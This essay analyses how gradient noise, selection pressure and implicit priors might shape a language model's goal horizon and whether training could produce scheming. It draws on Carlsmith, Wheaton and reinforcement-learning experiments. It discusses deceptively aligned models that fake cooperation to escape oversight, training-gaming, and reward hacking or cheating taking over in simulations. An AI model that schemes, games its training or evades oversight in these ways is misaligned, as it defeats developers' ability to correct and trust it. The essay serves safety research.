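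Carlsmith suggests reducing the shortfall by training longer on more data. In the restoring-pull model, this works only until the run is longer than its memory. After that, developers need a lower learning rate, a weaker decay or larger batches.

Slack can also exist without noise. A run may end before a weak push has moved the horizon, or there may be no series of small improvements that leads to the better model. Carlsmith's comparison with evolution is an example. Humans could leave more descendants than they do, and he imagines that much longer selection might produce creatures that try harder to do so. This is unfinished adaptation, which is closer to the frozen regime than to drift.

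Carlsmith tentatively thinks that pretraining has less slack than reinforcement learning. A short reinforcement-learning run ends before many weak pushes have had their full effect, which fits his ranking. Temperature alone would suggest the opposite, because it rises with the learning rate, and the pretraining rate above is 600 times the reinforcement-learning one. Temperature is therefore one of several sources of slack.

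Neither idea helps choose between goals that earn equal reward. In Carlsmith's example, the only gold objects a model sees in training are coins. It can learn to want coins or anything made of gold, and reducing slack favours neither goal. Likewise, two horizons that earn the same reward have the same exp(−L/τ) at every temperature, apart from any difference in the pull.

### Training that never settles

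Defenders of selection can reply that real training never reaches equilibrium, because the data change, the learning rate falls, and the run stops after a few memory lengths at most.

Weight sizes give direct evidence for this. *Weibull Weight-Scale Parameter Evolution under AdamW Training Dynamics* (2026) tracks the typical weight size in Pythia-70M, a small language model. In theory, that size has a target proportional to √(η/λ), set by the same balance between Adam's steps and decay as in the restoring-pull model. The target moved as the learning rate changed, and the weights lagged behind it. They overshot it, then shrank as decay caught up. While the weights were growing, the learning signal accounted for 88–94% of the forces on their scale, and noise contributed little. These measurements are of weight sizes, not goals, but they are evidence against treating a pretraining run as settled.

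A falling learning rate also makes the weights retain old updates for longer. Bergsma and colleagues show that an old update's contribution depends on the whole schedule, and that lowering the rate spreads the contributions more evenly over past updates. In the example of 100,000 updates with a weight decay of 0.1, a constant learning rate of 6×10^-4 gives the same push-to-noise ratio as a run without weight decay on a third as many samples. If the rate instead falls to a tenth of that along a cosine curve, the ratio matches a run without weight decay on about 85% as many samples. Most of the accumulation that the case for selection needs is then available.

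Experiments by Bergsma and colleagues suggest that the remaining noise still raises the loss. They trained a model of 610 million weights on 80 tokens per weight, lowering the learning rate steadily to zero. It reached a lower loss than the same model trained on 200 tokens per weight with a rate that fell only to a tenth of its peak. They attribute the improvement to averaging over more updates, which reduces gradient noise late in training.

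However, lowering the learning rate does not let every slope overcome the noise. Even perfect accumulation requires about (σ/s)² samples, which may be more than a very impatient model gets in training. A lower rate also shortens the steps as it reduces the temperature, so the horizon can stop moving before a small reward difference has had time to shift it.

Changing data can also weaken selection. With a restoring pull, the horizon follows a weighted average of recent slopes, so the effect of an advantage that appears for only part of a run fades afterwards. An advantage that appears late, once the model understands that it is in training, can affect the horizon only during the last and smallest steps of pretraining. Reinforcement learning then starts from the horizon pretraining left, and a weak reward slope may not move it far.

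## The case that other forces set the horizon

Both cases so far depend on a longer horizon earning slightly more reward, and they differ on whether that small advantage can outweigh the noise. But at the short horizons where a model starts, lengthening the horizon may earn the same reward or less. Even where it earns more, other steady pushes on the same weights may be far stronger. Either way, something other than minibatch noise could determine the horizon.

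### A first step that earns nothing

Wheaton writes about deceptive alignment, which is close to scheming. A deceptively aligned model has a wrong goal and cooperates during training so that it can escape oversight and pursue that goal later. Wheaton considers a model that understands its training but has only a short-term goal. Faking cooperation makes sense for this model only if it values what it could achieve after escaping more than what it could achieve before. With a lot of training still ahead, that takes a very long horizon. A tiny increase in the horizon doesn't make faking worthwhile, but it gives the model a second aim that competes with reward in the current episode. Wheaton therefore expects gradients to push against longer-term goals until their horizons are long enough to make deception worthwhile.

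He applies the same reasoning to situational awareness. Awareness and long-term goals each help a model to deceive only if it already has the other. Suppose the extra reward is proportional to a·h, where a measures awareness and h the horizon. The slope in a is then proportional to h, and the slope in h is proportional to a. If a model has neither, both slopes are zero, but once it has some of one, the reward rises with the other.

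A model could become aware of its situation before it develops a longer goal horizon, for unrelated reasons. A commenter replying to Wheaton (DavidW) on the Effective Altruism Forum gave the example of an AI that helps to develop other AIs, learns how developers train such models, and then realises that it is one of them. The commenter argued that a longer horizon could then raise the model's score through training-gaming.

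Wheaton replied that this assumes the capacity for deception, when his argument is about how a model would acquire that capacity. Another reader suggested that horizons might jump, much as some people suddenly come to care about the far future. Wheaton answered that the weights would still have to be at a point where an infinitesimal shift towards long-term goals improves performance on the current batch. The first commenter's reply explains why a model scores better once its horizon is long, and shows that a small increase improves the score only if the horizon is already near the length at which gaming starts.

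Adding a small penalty to the toy discount model gives a rough idea of how near g must be to 1 before a longer horizon increases reward. Suppose gaming is worth 2% of the reward, and the distraction of longer-term aims reduces reward by 0.01 of its value per unit of g, so that a model loses only 0.0009 in going from g = 0.9 to g = 0.99. Net reward then falls as g increases to about 0.994, where an outcome loses half its value in 115 episodes, and rises above that point.

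Noise could carry the horizon across this dip, but only if the dip is very shallow. In the previous section's example, the temperature was about 7×10^-8. The dip is more than 10,000 times as deep, so the horizon would practically never cross it. A dip of 10^-8 would hardly hinder it. When the slope is negative, then, noise could matter only if distraction barely hurts performance, which could happen if training rarely offers a choice between coins now and coins later. Carlsmith mentions a lack of such choices as one reason a model might learn to want coins over all time.

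### Whether small steps can reach scheming

Wheaton's objection concerns the start of the path, and Carlsmith raises a similar doubt about the whole of it. For training to lengthen a model's horizon because scheming earns reward, there must be a continuous path from the short-term goal to the long-term one, and each tiny change along it must raise the reward. A model whose curiosity extends slightly further into the future may not scheme, particularly if it still can't escape modification within the new horizon. Removing the time limit altogether would be enough to lead to scheming, but Carlsmith is unsure that any small change to the weights would do that.

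Carlsmith asks the reader to imagine a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family in the near future. He thinks a small enough change in the strengths of the man's synapses could not turn him into a longtermist, someone who gives great weight to the distant future. The man's wants, habits and plans depend on one another, so changing his time horizon would mean changing much else about him. Some accounts of scheming describe a general "goal-achieving engine" with a separate slot for the goal, so that training can replace the goal and leave the rest alone. If models are more like the man, training would have to change more than the goal to lengthen their horizons.

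Carlsmith then cautions that his intuition may be wrong, because people find it hard to judge whether a series of small improvements connects two points in a space with billions of dimensions. Some have wrongly concluded that eyes could not evolve, though a light-sensitive patch is useful before it becomes a cup, and a cup before it has a lens. He adds that SGD may work as well as it does because high-dimensional spaces often contain paths nobody would have predicted.

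A crude calculation partly supports him. Where the reward has no slope in any direction, the model is at a true peak only if the reward curves downwards in all of them. If each of 100 independent directions had an even chance of curving upwards, the chance of a true peak would be about one in 10^30. Real networks don't have independent curvatures, but the calculation suggests why training seldom runs out of ways to improve the model. It doesn't show which improvements training will find, though, and the nearest may well be a better short-term goal.

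Wheaton argues that a model which already understands what its developers want only needs its goal to point to that understanding. The training examples that penalize a wrong goal also correct it. Robert Kirk, commenting on evhub's post, argues that if a model fully understands the training process, redirecting its goal to the training objective should be about as easy as making its present goal long-term. It might even be easier, because the model wouldn't need to plan as far ahead.

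If either of them is right, the slope is temporary. Suppose that the extra reward from gaming is proportional to the gap between the model's goal and the rewarded one, and that corrections to the goal shrink this gap by 1% per update. The pushes on the horizon then add up to at most 100 times the first push, however long the run lasts. Noise keeps accumulating, so the ratio of total push to accumulated noise peaks after about 125 updates and then declines. Once the gap has closed, gaming no longer favors longer horizons, and noise may move the horizon freely unless distraction costs or something else holds it in place.

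### Motives that earn the same reward

Under the behavioral selection model, models that want reward or something close to it ("fitness-seekers"), schemers, and patchworks of narrow motives ("optimal kludges") could all earn about the same reward, so which kind emerges, if any does, depends on properties other than fitness. *Fitness-Seekers*, a later post by the writer behind the behavioral selection model on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, calls these properties "implicit priors".

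Simplicity is one of the other forces that could set the horizon. A schemer and a fitness-seeker each have a single goal that applies in every context, whereas a kludge needs many. Another is how much reasoning a motive requires, which counts against a long horizon. In favor of a long horizon, Carlsmith notes a classic argument that scheming would serve many different long-term goals, so training has many ways to arrive at it. He also points out that a long horizon need not be sinister. For example, a model could try to earn high reward because it wants its developers to get pay rises and expects high reward to lead to them.

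Implicit priors, unlike drift, favour the same outcome in every run. Under drift, two runs that differ only in the random order of the data could end with different horizons. If simplicity strongly favours a short horizon, both runs should end with a short one.

Gradient noise can move the weights even when something else sets the horizon. Suppose that a thousand times as many settings of the weights give a short horizon as give a long one, and that both horizons lead to the same reward. Once a run has settled, the odds are 1,000 to 1 in favour of the short horizon, whatever the noise temperature. If the run ends before it settles, the starting point matters more.

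The temperature matters when the rewards are nearly but not exactly equal. A reward advantage of ΔR multiplies the long horizon's odds by exp(ΔR/τ), so the long horizon needs an advantage of 6.9τ to overcome a thousandfold disadvantage in the number of settings. At a temperature of 7×10^-8, that is about 5×10^-7. A tenfold smaller batch would raise both the temperature and the required advantage tenfold. An implicit prior can therefore outweigh a small reward advantage, and the noise determines how small that advantage must be.

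Hubinger doubts that deceptive and non-deceptive models are so closely matched. When another commenter asked how his estimates would change if training pushed two or four times as hard against deception, he replied that this amounts to only one or two bits, where each bit is a factor of two. He would be surprised if the gap between the two kinds of model were that small, in either direction, in almost any training setup. He offered no calculation, but if he is right, modest changes in gradient noise would seldom change which kind emerges.

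### Updates made for other reasons

A model's goal horizon can change systematically even if it has no effect on reward, because the weights that set it also affect behavior that does. Breeders call the same effect correlated response. Selecting only for heavier animals usually produces taller ones too, because many of the same genes affect both traits.

The one-number model can include this effect. Suppose that reward depends on the horizon h, with slope s, and on a skill k, with slope u. The skill might be keeping track of a long task. Both depend on the same weights, and the units are such that the gradients of h and k with respect to those weights, written ∇h and ∇k, each have length 1. An SGD update moves the weights along s·∇h + u·∇k. The part of this movement that changes the horizon gives

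average change in h at one update = η · (s + ρ·u)

where ρ is the overlap between the two gradients, the cosine of the angle between them. It is 0 if improving the skill leaves the horizon alone, positive if it lengthens the horizon and negative if it shortens it. Write q for the correlated push ρ·u. If the skill's slope is a million times the horizon's, an overlap of one part in a thousand makes q a thousand times as large as s.

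The table uses invented slopes, with the direct slope s set to one millionth of the single-sample noise σ. It also uses the largest maths run from Wei and colleagues.

| Steady push on the horizon | Net push | Ratio of push to noise after the run | Chance that the horizon is longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct slope only | s | 0.0018 | 50.07% |
| Skill lengthens the horizon, q = 1,000s | 1,001s | 1.8 | 96% |
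| Skill shortens the horizon, q = −1,000s | −999s | −1.8 | 4% |

The direct slope is positive in all three rows, but which way the horizon probably moves depends on the sign of q. The direct slope alone would need about 10^12 samples to match the noise, while the net push, which includes the correlated push, needs about a million.

The gradient for another skill will almost inevitably overlap somewhat with the direction that changes the horizon, because two random directions in a space of a billion weights typically have a cosine of about 3×10^-5, positive or negative. In the toy discount model, the direct slope on the horizon is around 10^-45 for a very impatient model, so almost any skill that the model is still learning would incidentally push harder on the horizon than the direct slope does.

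Training on long tasks is the obvious candidate for a force that consistently pushes towards longer horizons. The Advocate, a speaker in *a dialogue on deceptive alignment risks*, worries most that deceptive alignment will emerge after pretraining, during reinforcement learning on long-horizon tasks. A model that learns to work towards a result hours away may become more patient in general. Developers have a commercial reason to train for this, and DavidW agrees that they probably will, but he expects them to start with short-term rewards, which would give the model time to learn the intended goal first. Wheaton argues that rewarding a model for results in a later episode simply lengthens the episode, and that the model's patience probably won't generalise beyond that.

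Suppose that a model's horizon tracks the length of its tasks, so that an outcome loses half its value for each task-length of delay. On tasks of 100 steps, the value of a payoff 100,000 steps away is halved 1,000 times, to about 10^-301 of its full value. If the tasks grow to 10,000 steps, the value of the same payoff is halved only ten times, to about a thousandth. The longer tasks would then have extended the horizon through nearly all of the flat region, where the gaming advantage is too weak to lengthen it. But if the payoff is release to users after a fixed number of tasks, longer tasks delay it proportionally, and the model discounts it as much as before.

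Training for other skills could favour a shorter horizon. Developers may reward a model for finishing quickly or penalise work that nobody asked for, and the habits this teaches seem likely to go with a shorter horizon. Developers can also change the mix of tasks during a run, which would change q. Suppose that q stays a thousand times as large as s but switches sign at random every 100 updates. The correlated pushes would then partly cancel, as noise does, but the direct slope would still need about 10^8 updates to overtake them. Larger batches wouldn't reduce this fluctuation, because it comes from the choice of tasks and not from the sampling of examples. The horizon would wander, but minibatch noise would not be the main cause.

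Minibatch noise matters again where the pushes nearly cancel, or where the horizon depends on weights that do little else.

Carlsmith describes another possible influence, which need not involve a reward slope. Training may leave a model with a messy mix of habits and half-formed wants, and the model may later reflect on them and decide that it really wants as many coins as possible over all time. Some people arrive at very long-term aims in roughly this way. Carlsmith doubts that they are much of a guide to AI, since many people never reflect on their goals like this and many who do still choose short-term ones. If a model did come to long-term goals this way, noise could have helped shape the habits and wants it started with, but the model's own reasoning would have lengthened its goals.

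## How noisy are the gradients in language-model training?

The calculations so far either set the noise σ to 1 or stated the slope as a fraction of it. Researchers have measured gradient noise in real training runs, including runs on language models, but they measured it for the gradient as a whole, and a goal horizon depends on only a small part of the gradient.

### The noise scale

The usual measure is the noise scale, which *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* set out in its present form in order to predict how large a batch is worth using. In its simple version, it adds up the variance of the single-sample gradient over all the weights and divides by the squared length of the average gradient G:

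ν = (total variance of the single-sample gradient) / |G|²

The squared error of a gradient averaged over B samples is then ν/B times |G|² on average. When B equals ν, the error is about as large as the gradient itself. Doubling the batch nearly doubles the progress per update when B is well below ν, but adds almost no progress when B is well above it.

The 2018 paper tested this on image recognition, text prediction and games. The batch size at which training became half as efficient ranged from 20 images for a small image-compression network to more than 10 million observations for the team version of the video game Dota 2. This batch size typically grew at least tenfold over a training run, and the noise scale grew with it. The proposed explanation is that the average gradient shrinks as the model improves while the noise stays about the same. The growing noise scale need not make a horizon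 harder to select, because the slope on the horizon can stay constant while the model finishes learning other things.

The only language model in that work was small, had an older design, and was trained to predict text. The same work predicts larger noise scales in reinforcement learning when rewards are sparse or tasks are long, as they are in much of the training of current language models.

### Reinforcement learning on a 30-billion-weight model

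In *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a language model with about 30 billion weights, on maths problems. They used GRPO, a method that samples several responses to each prompt and compares each response's reward with the group's average. They sampled 8 responses per prompt and used between 64 and 4,096 prompts per update.

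The length of the batch gradient gives an indirect measure of the noise. Its square averages |G|²·(1 + ν/B). If the gradient is mostly signal, averaging more responses leaves its length nearly unchanged. If it is mostly noise, the length falls with the square root of the batch size, which gives a slope of −0.5 on a log-log plot. The measured slope from 64 to 1,024 prompts was −0.468, so most of each batch gradient was noise. The curve flattened only at the top of the range, where going from 2,048 to 4,096 prompts reduced the length to 0.823 of its previous value. Pure noise would have reduced it to 0.707.

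Li and colleagues do not estimate ν, but that last doubling allows a rough estimate. Putting 0.823 into the formula gives a noise scale of about 30,000 responses. With that value, the formula predicts a slope of −0.46 over the smaller batches, close to the measured one. The table uses this noise scale to estimate the cosine between a batch gradient and the true gradient, where 1 means their directions agree exactly and 0 means they don't agree at all.

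| Prompts per update | Responses per update | Updates to reach the target score | Estimated cosine with the true gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 512 | 200 | 0.13 |
| 128 | 1,024 | 120 | 0.18 |
| 256 | 2,048 | 60 | 0.25 |
| 512 | 4,096 | 30 | 0.35 |
| 1,024 | 8,192 | 15 | 0.46 |
| 2,048 | 16,384 | 12 | 0.59 |
| 4,096 | 32,768 | 6 | 0.72 |

The estimate is fragile because the runs with different batch sizes produced different models, and something other than the noise scale could have flattened the curve. Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with PPO on a different model and found a similar slope, −0.471, up to 2,048 responses. The same arithmetic gives inconsistent noise scales for that experiment, about 13,500 responses from the slope and about 1,200 from the last doubling of batch size.

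The third column is more relevant to the case for selection. From 128 to 1,024 prompts, every run needed about 123,000 responses to reach the target, whether it spread them over 120 noisy updates or 15 less noisy ones. The learning rate rose with the square root of the batch size, following the rule for Adam. So the noise averaged out across updates, at least for the skill that the reward measured directly. Beyond 1,024 prompts, the runs needed 60% more responses.

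*Some Interesting Papers on RLVR*, a forum post on reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards, describes a paper that found such training changes a model's weights mostly along a single pattern. The pattern stays consistent enough that a few early checkpoints predict the final model. A steady push would produce this result after the noise in other directions had partly cancelled. I don't think we can infer anything from it about a goal horizon that lies outside the pattern.

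Responses to the same prompt also share some of their noise. Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, split the variance of a batch gradient into two parts:

variance = (W + m·K) / B

Here W is the variation between responses to one prompt, K is the variation between prompts, and m is the number of responses per prompt. For a fixed total of B responses, the noise is lowest when every response answers a different prompt. In a test of a 7-billion-weight model, eight responses per prompt gave noisier gradients than one, and the gap was wider when the prompts came from several subjects. Li and colleagues, by contrast, saw little difference between 8 and 16 responses per prompt with the same total number of responses. Their prompts were all maths, which would keep K small, and a larger group also gives a better average to compare each response with.

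For a goal horizon, K could be the larger part, because long projects might reward patience and quick questions might penalise it.

### Longer tasks, noisier gradients

Wei and colleagues, at Scale AI, studied how noise depends on the length of a task, in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. For a batch of size B, they approximate the expected cosine between the batch gradient and the true gradient as

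expected cosine ≈ c / √(1 + ν/B)

The number c is the cosine between the estimator's average gradient and the true gradient. It is 1 for an unbiased estimator. The table above uses this formula with c = 1.

They also prove a limit on how fast the noise can grow. In the simplest policy-gradient method, one attempt of H actions contributes its reward times the sum of H terms, one for each action. Each term is the gradient of that action's log-probability, and it averages zero given everything that came before. The products of different terms therefore also average zero, and the expected squared length of the sum is just the sum of the H expected squared lengths. If each of those is at most C and the reward lies between 0 and 1, then

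variance ≤ C·H, and ν ≤ C·H/|G|² − 1

If the gradient norm |G| does not shrink as tasks get longer, the noise scale can grow at most in proportion to the task length H. If reward accumulates at every step, the standard upper bound on the variance grows with H³ instead.

Wei and colleagues measured the noise scale in two simulated control tasks: Pendulum, in which a controller swings up a pole, and HalfCheetah, in which it makes a jointed figure run. They estimated the true gradient from about two million attempts at each checkpoint. The formula then predicted the cosines at smaller batch sizes with a median error of 0.003 in HalfCheetah and 0.015 in Pendulum. The noise scales under GRPO were:

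| Task | 5 actions | 25 actions | 200 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 13 | 447 | 533 |
| HalfCheetah | 144 | 1,949 | 4,032 |

The noise scale grows unevenly. In Pendulum, an increase from 25 to 200 actions barely raised it, because the true gradient grew too. These controllers also have only a few thousand weights, and the published noise scales cover only the control tasks.

The language-model runs are less direct evidence for the same conclusion. On maths, GRPO matched PPO, whose critic reduces noise, at 256 to 1,024 attempts per update. On command-line tasks, it needed 2,048. Those tasks allowed 16 times as much text, but they also differed in other ways, and Wei and colleagues ran each configuration only once. *SocialRL* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to expect extra noise in long conversations. GRPO compares all conversations with one average, even when one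 is close to agreement and another is breaking down, and in the paper's derivation the resulting mismatch adds up over the turns.

The proof also works along a single direction in weight space. If C now bounds the squared size of each action's term along the horizon direction, the noise in that direction is again at most C·H. But only actions that depend on the horizon contribute, so the noise is far smaller when the horizon affects one decision in a thousand than when it affects every word.

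### From the whole gradient to one direction

The noise scale compares all of the noise with all of the signal, but a slope on the horizon competes only with the noise along its own direction. The squared gradient and the variance both divide up exactly among perpendicular directions. Let p be the share of the total variance that falls along the horizon direction, and q the share of the squared gradient. Then

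(σ/s)² = ν · p/q

This threshold is the number of samples at which the accumulated push equals the accumulated noise. For a typical direction, p and q are equal, at about one part in 30 billion for Qwen3-30B-A3B, so the threshold is ν, or 30,000 responses. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* warns that different components of the gradient can have very different noise scales, and there is no reason to expect the direction that changes the goal horizon to be typical.

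Suppose the slope on the horizon is a millionth of the length of the whole gradient, so q is 10^-12. The table combines this invented slope with the estimate of ν from the Li experiment and the 3.3 million attempts in Wei and colleagues' largest maths run.

| Noise along the horizon direction | Share of total variance, p | Samples for push to match noise | Push divided by noise after 3.3 million samples |
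|---|---|---|---|
| A thousandth of the average direction's | 3×10^-14 | 1,000 | 57 |
| The same as the average direction's | 3×10^-11 | 1 million | 1.8 |
| 1% of all the noise | 10^-2 | 3×10^14 | 0.0001 |

The first row describes weights that do little except set the horizon. The last row describes a horizon linked to something that varies in almost every response, such as how long the model works before it answers. Whenever a long response happens to succeed, the update reinforces longer responses and would lengthen the horizon too. A slope ten times smaller would multiply every threshold in the table by 100.

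*GradAlign* (2026) comes close to measuring gradient noise along a single direction. It estimates how well the gradient from one maths problem agrees with the gradient on a separate set of test problems, using a language model with 1.5 billion weights. Across problems, two independent estimates of this agreement had a correlation of 0.30 with 32 responses per problem, 0.49 with 128 and 0.79 with 512. If noise variance falls in proportion to the number of responses, the last two figures both imply that it equals the variance from real differences between problems at about 135 responses. The signal should be unusually strong in the direction that improves test scores, so measuring the signal for a goal horizon would probably take many more responses.

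Noise along a known direction is easy to measure. If the noise is roughly Gaussian, a thousand responses would give σ to within about 2%. The slope s is much harder to measure, because estimating it with an error no larger than s itself takes (σ/s)² responses, the same number that training needs for the push to match the noise. Researchers would also have to find the direction that sets a model's horizon, if a single direction does.

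### How large the runs are

The threshold means little without the number of samples in a run. In research experiments, Li and colleagues needed 100,000 to 200,000 responses to reach their target, and Wei and colleagues used up to 3.3 million attempts. All the language-model work by Wei and colleagues, including tuning and evaluation, took about 21,000 H100 GPU-hours. Reinforcement learning of frontier models could involve far more updates and samples, but the numbers are uncertain. A run of a billion attempts could detect a slope about 17 times smaller than the largest maths run could. Placing a frontier run in one of the three regimes would also require knowing its learning rate and number of updates, which limit how far the horizon can move.

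## Does the advantage stay tiny or grow?

The thresholds so far assume that the slope on the horizon stays the same size throughout a run. That is unlikely in reinforcement learning, because an update can reinforce only what the model did. If a behaviour appears in one attempt in 10,000, training barely reinforces it, but the reinforcement strengthens as the behaviour becomes more common. A tiny advantage can therefore grow by itself, unless noise wipes it out first.

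### A rare behaviour that pays slightly more

Suppose that a model has two ways of doing a task. It takes the rare one, which might be gaming its training, with probability p, and the rare one earns Δ more reward on average. Let θ be the log-odds of the rare behaviour, ln(p/(1−p)), and suppose that training adjusts θ directly. Expected reward is a constant plus p·Δ, and the derivative of p with respect to θ is p(1−p), so

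slope on the log-odds = p(1−p)·Δ

*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) shows that, with any number of options, the slope on each option's parameter is its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average.

Measure time t in updates multiplied by the learning rate. While p is small, it grows at the rate Δ·p², which means that 1/p falls by Δ per unit of time. It would reach zero after

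t ≈ 1/(p·Δ)

where p is the starting probability. The approximation fails shortly before then, when p is no longer small and the behaviour rapidly takes over. With p = 10^-4 and Δ = 0.1, this gives 100,000 units of time, and the exact equation puts p at one half after 100,174. Half of the wait passes while p rises from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, so halfway to take-off the behaviour would still look negligible.

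The noise also shrinks with p, as it did in the case for selection for a weight that affects only whether to game. An attempt that contains the behaviour moves θ by (1−p) times the difference between its reward and the average, and any other attempt moves it by only −p times that difference. *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) describes the same effect: the parameter of a sampled action moves in proportion to one minus its probability, so a rare action moves by almost a full step. Nearly all the noise therefore comes from the few attempts that contain the behaviour. If σ² now stands for the variance of the reward, the variance of one attempt's update is about σ²·p(1−p). Dividing by the squared slope gives

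samples for the push to match the noise ≈ σ²/(p·Δ²)

If half of all attempts earn a pass-or-fail reward, its standard deviation is 0.5. With the same p and Δ as before, the push matches the noise after 0.25/(10^-4 × 0.01) = 250,000 samples. About 25 of these contain the rare behaviour, which is the number needed to detect a difference of 0.1 in average reward when the standard deviation is 0.5.

If the weight also does other work that keeps the noise variance at σ², the requirement becomes σ²/(p²·Δ²), or 2.5 billion samples.

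### When the wait outlasts the noise

With learning rate η and batch size B, take-off needs about B/(η·p·Δ) samples. Dividing this by the number of samples at which the push matches the noise gives B·Δ/(η·σ²), which doesn't depend on p. So under plain SGD, rarity delays take-off but doesn't make the outcome more random. The ratio is half of Δ/T, where T is the temperature from the case for drift.

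The table compares three learning rates, all with p = 10^-4, Δ = 0.1, σ = 0.5 and batches of 512. The learning rate applies directly to the log-odds, so it isn't comparable with the rates developers set for individual weights. The last two columns ignore the rise in p before take-off.

| Learning rate on the log-odds | Updates until take-off | Uses of the behaviour by then | Factor by which luck typically changes p |
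|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 5,120 | 1.07 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 51 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 5 | 9 |

At the lowest rate, noise barely affects when take-off happens. At the highest, the outcome depends on five uses of the behaviour. If they happen to fail, the model tries the behaviour less often, and both the push and the noise shrink.

Adam makes noise matter more for rare behaviours. Its denominator for this weight shrinks in proportion to √p, so the push per update falls as √p instead of p. Making a behaviour 100 times rarer therefore delays take-off only tenfold, but it still takes 100 times as many samples to distinguish the advantage from noise. If a behaviour is rare enough, noise can change its log-odds substantially before there are enough samples to detect its advantage.

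### Rare behaviours in small language models

In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) tested how training picks up a rare behaviour. They trained small language models from scratch on text puzzles in which, for example, a key usually opens a chest, but sometimes the lock has changed and only a hammer works. After two failures with the key, the hammer is more likely to work. They varied how often players in the training games switched at that point, and then applied GRPO. Because GRPO compares attempts at the same puzzle, a group of attempts teaches the model to switch only if at least one of them uses the hammer and wins.

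Of 210 runs, 138 learned to switch on none of the nine test rules, 53 on all nine, and 19 on some. The researchers used the base model to calculate, before training, how many groups should contain a winning switch. When they expected about 10 such groups, one in ten runs learned to switch. That rose to half with about 35 and nine in ten with about 80. When switches made up 1 in 232 or fewer of the decisions in the training games, none of 90 runs learned to switch, and reinforcement learning removed a quarter to a half of the small probability the model had given to switching. The researchers explain that training kept rewarding the key, which usually works. But with four or eight times as many attempts at the 1-in-232 level, 15 of 20 runs learned to switch.

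By the slow-start formula, the behaviour should also appear about the same number of times before take-off, however rare it was at the start. If take-off needs B/(η·p·Δ) samples, that number is about B/(η·Δ). A lower learning rate should raise it, and in the experiments, take-off did need two or three times as many successful groups when the learning rate was lower.

Noise seems to explain less of the threshold. Given the puzzle's odds, the hammer wins 57% of the time after two failures and the key wins 35%, so the push should match the noise after about five uses of the hammer, well below 35 successes. Luck still matters near the threshold. A run with 10 expected successful groups would almost never reach 35 by chance, yet one in ten such runs takes off, probably because early successes make later ones more likely.

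These models had at most 85 million weights and a vocabulary of 108 words. *Investigating reward hacking*, by the research group EleutherAI, tested many variations of reinforcement learning on larger models, mainly versions of Qwen 3 with 8 and 14 billion weights. The models learned to exploit flaws in the scoring of coding tasks very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for such flaws. They could have been in the long wait before this behaviour takes off, or it might never have taken off.

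### Early leads between equal rivals

A rare behaviour may also compete with others that earn the same reward. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) analyse a model that is a weighted mixture of fixed policies, where training changes only the weights. They prove that under the exact gradient, the weight of every policy that earns less than the best one tends to zero, and that when two policies tie for best, the ratio of the more common to the less common keeps rising. The more common policy is sampled more often and so gets a larger update, which makes it more common still. This feedback weakens as the average reward approaches the best reward, because the size of the update depends on the gap between them.

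They also tested selection on Gemma 3 1B, a language model with about a billion weights. They first trained it to answer as "Alice" or "Bob" with equal probability. Alice answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and Bob did the reverse. After reinforcement learning on A alone, the model almost always answered as Alice. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A and fell from 40% to zero on B. The two policies earned very different rewards on A and both were common at the start, so early luck was unlikely to change the result.

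Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* simulates the harder case, in which two behaviours earn the same reward and start out equally common. When training follows the exact gradient, neither behaviour gains a lead. When updates are estimated from small samples, different runs end up with very different mixtures of the two behaviours. Larger batches and a lower learning rate reduce the differences between runs.

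In another of Geodesic's simulations, a model can solve 80% of its tasks honestly and can cheat successfully on all of them. If cheating starts out rare, the model learns the honest solution first. Cheating then earns only 0.2 more reward than the model's current behavior, so it spreads slowly, but under the exact gradient it eventually takes over. A long horizon that recovers the last 2% of the reward would take longer to spread. In the formula above, reducing Δ from 0.1 to 0.02 makes the wait five times as long and raises the number of samples needed to match the noise from 250,000 to 6.25 million.

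### A toy model of reward-seeking

*Physics of RL*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, treats a whole way of reasoning as the rare behaviour. It calls a model a reward-seeker if it habitually reasons about how to get reward and acts on that, whether it wants reward for itself or as a means to something else. Each training environment has three quantities that change during training:

- the propensity, which is the probability that an attempt uses reward-seeking reasoning;
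- the reward-seeking skill, which is the average reward when it does;
- the local skill, which is the average reward when it doesn't.

The skill gap is the reward-seeking skill minus the local skill. Each skill improves faster the higher its "learnability" and the more attempts use it. Progress in one environment can also transfer to others.

In a single environment, reward-seeking wins if it starts out more skilled and the local skill doesn't catch up too quickly, or if the two start equal but reward-seeking improves much faster. Adding environments helps reward-seeking when its gains transfer between them better than local skills do. In the post, reward-seeking takes over once the environments are diverse enough, and the rarer it is at the start, the more environments this takes. The boundary between where it takes over and where it doesn't is roughly a straight line on a plot with logarithmic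 axes.

The slow-start formula suggests why. Suppose all M environments push on one shared propensity, while each local skill must be learned separately. The shared propensity then takes off after a time of 1/(M·p·Δ), which must be before the local skills close the gap. If p = 10^-4, Δ = 0.1, and the gap closes after 1,000 units of time, reward-seeking needs about 100 environments to take off in time. If p = 10^-5, it needs about 1,000.

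The post's writer warns against taking the model's details seriously. The model assumes that learning a local skill never helps the reward-seeking skill, that transfers add up, and that each attempt is either entirely reward-seeking or not reward-seeking at all. The writer proposes testing the dynamics in small language models where researchers could set or measure the skill gap and the transfer. A commenter wanted the model to include a drawback to reward-seeking, since reasoning that is only added on top of a local skill may not be worthwhile.

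### Putting a longer horizon in its place

The argument is weaker for a longer horizon than for reward-seeking. Reasoning about the grader can improve the score on the same attempt, whereas a longer horizon helps only through the model gaming its training. Its skill gap is therefore zero until the model is aware of its training and expects a distant payoff.

Transfer could favour a longer horizon if one mechanism controls how patient the model is in every environment. But many tasks are short and don't use that mechanism, so adding them to training would do little to strengthen it.

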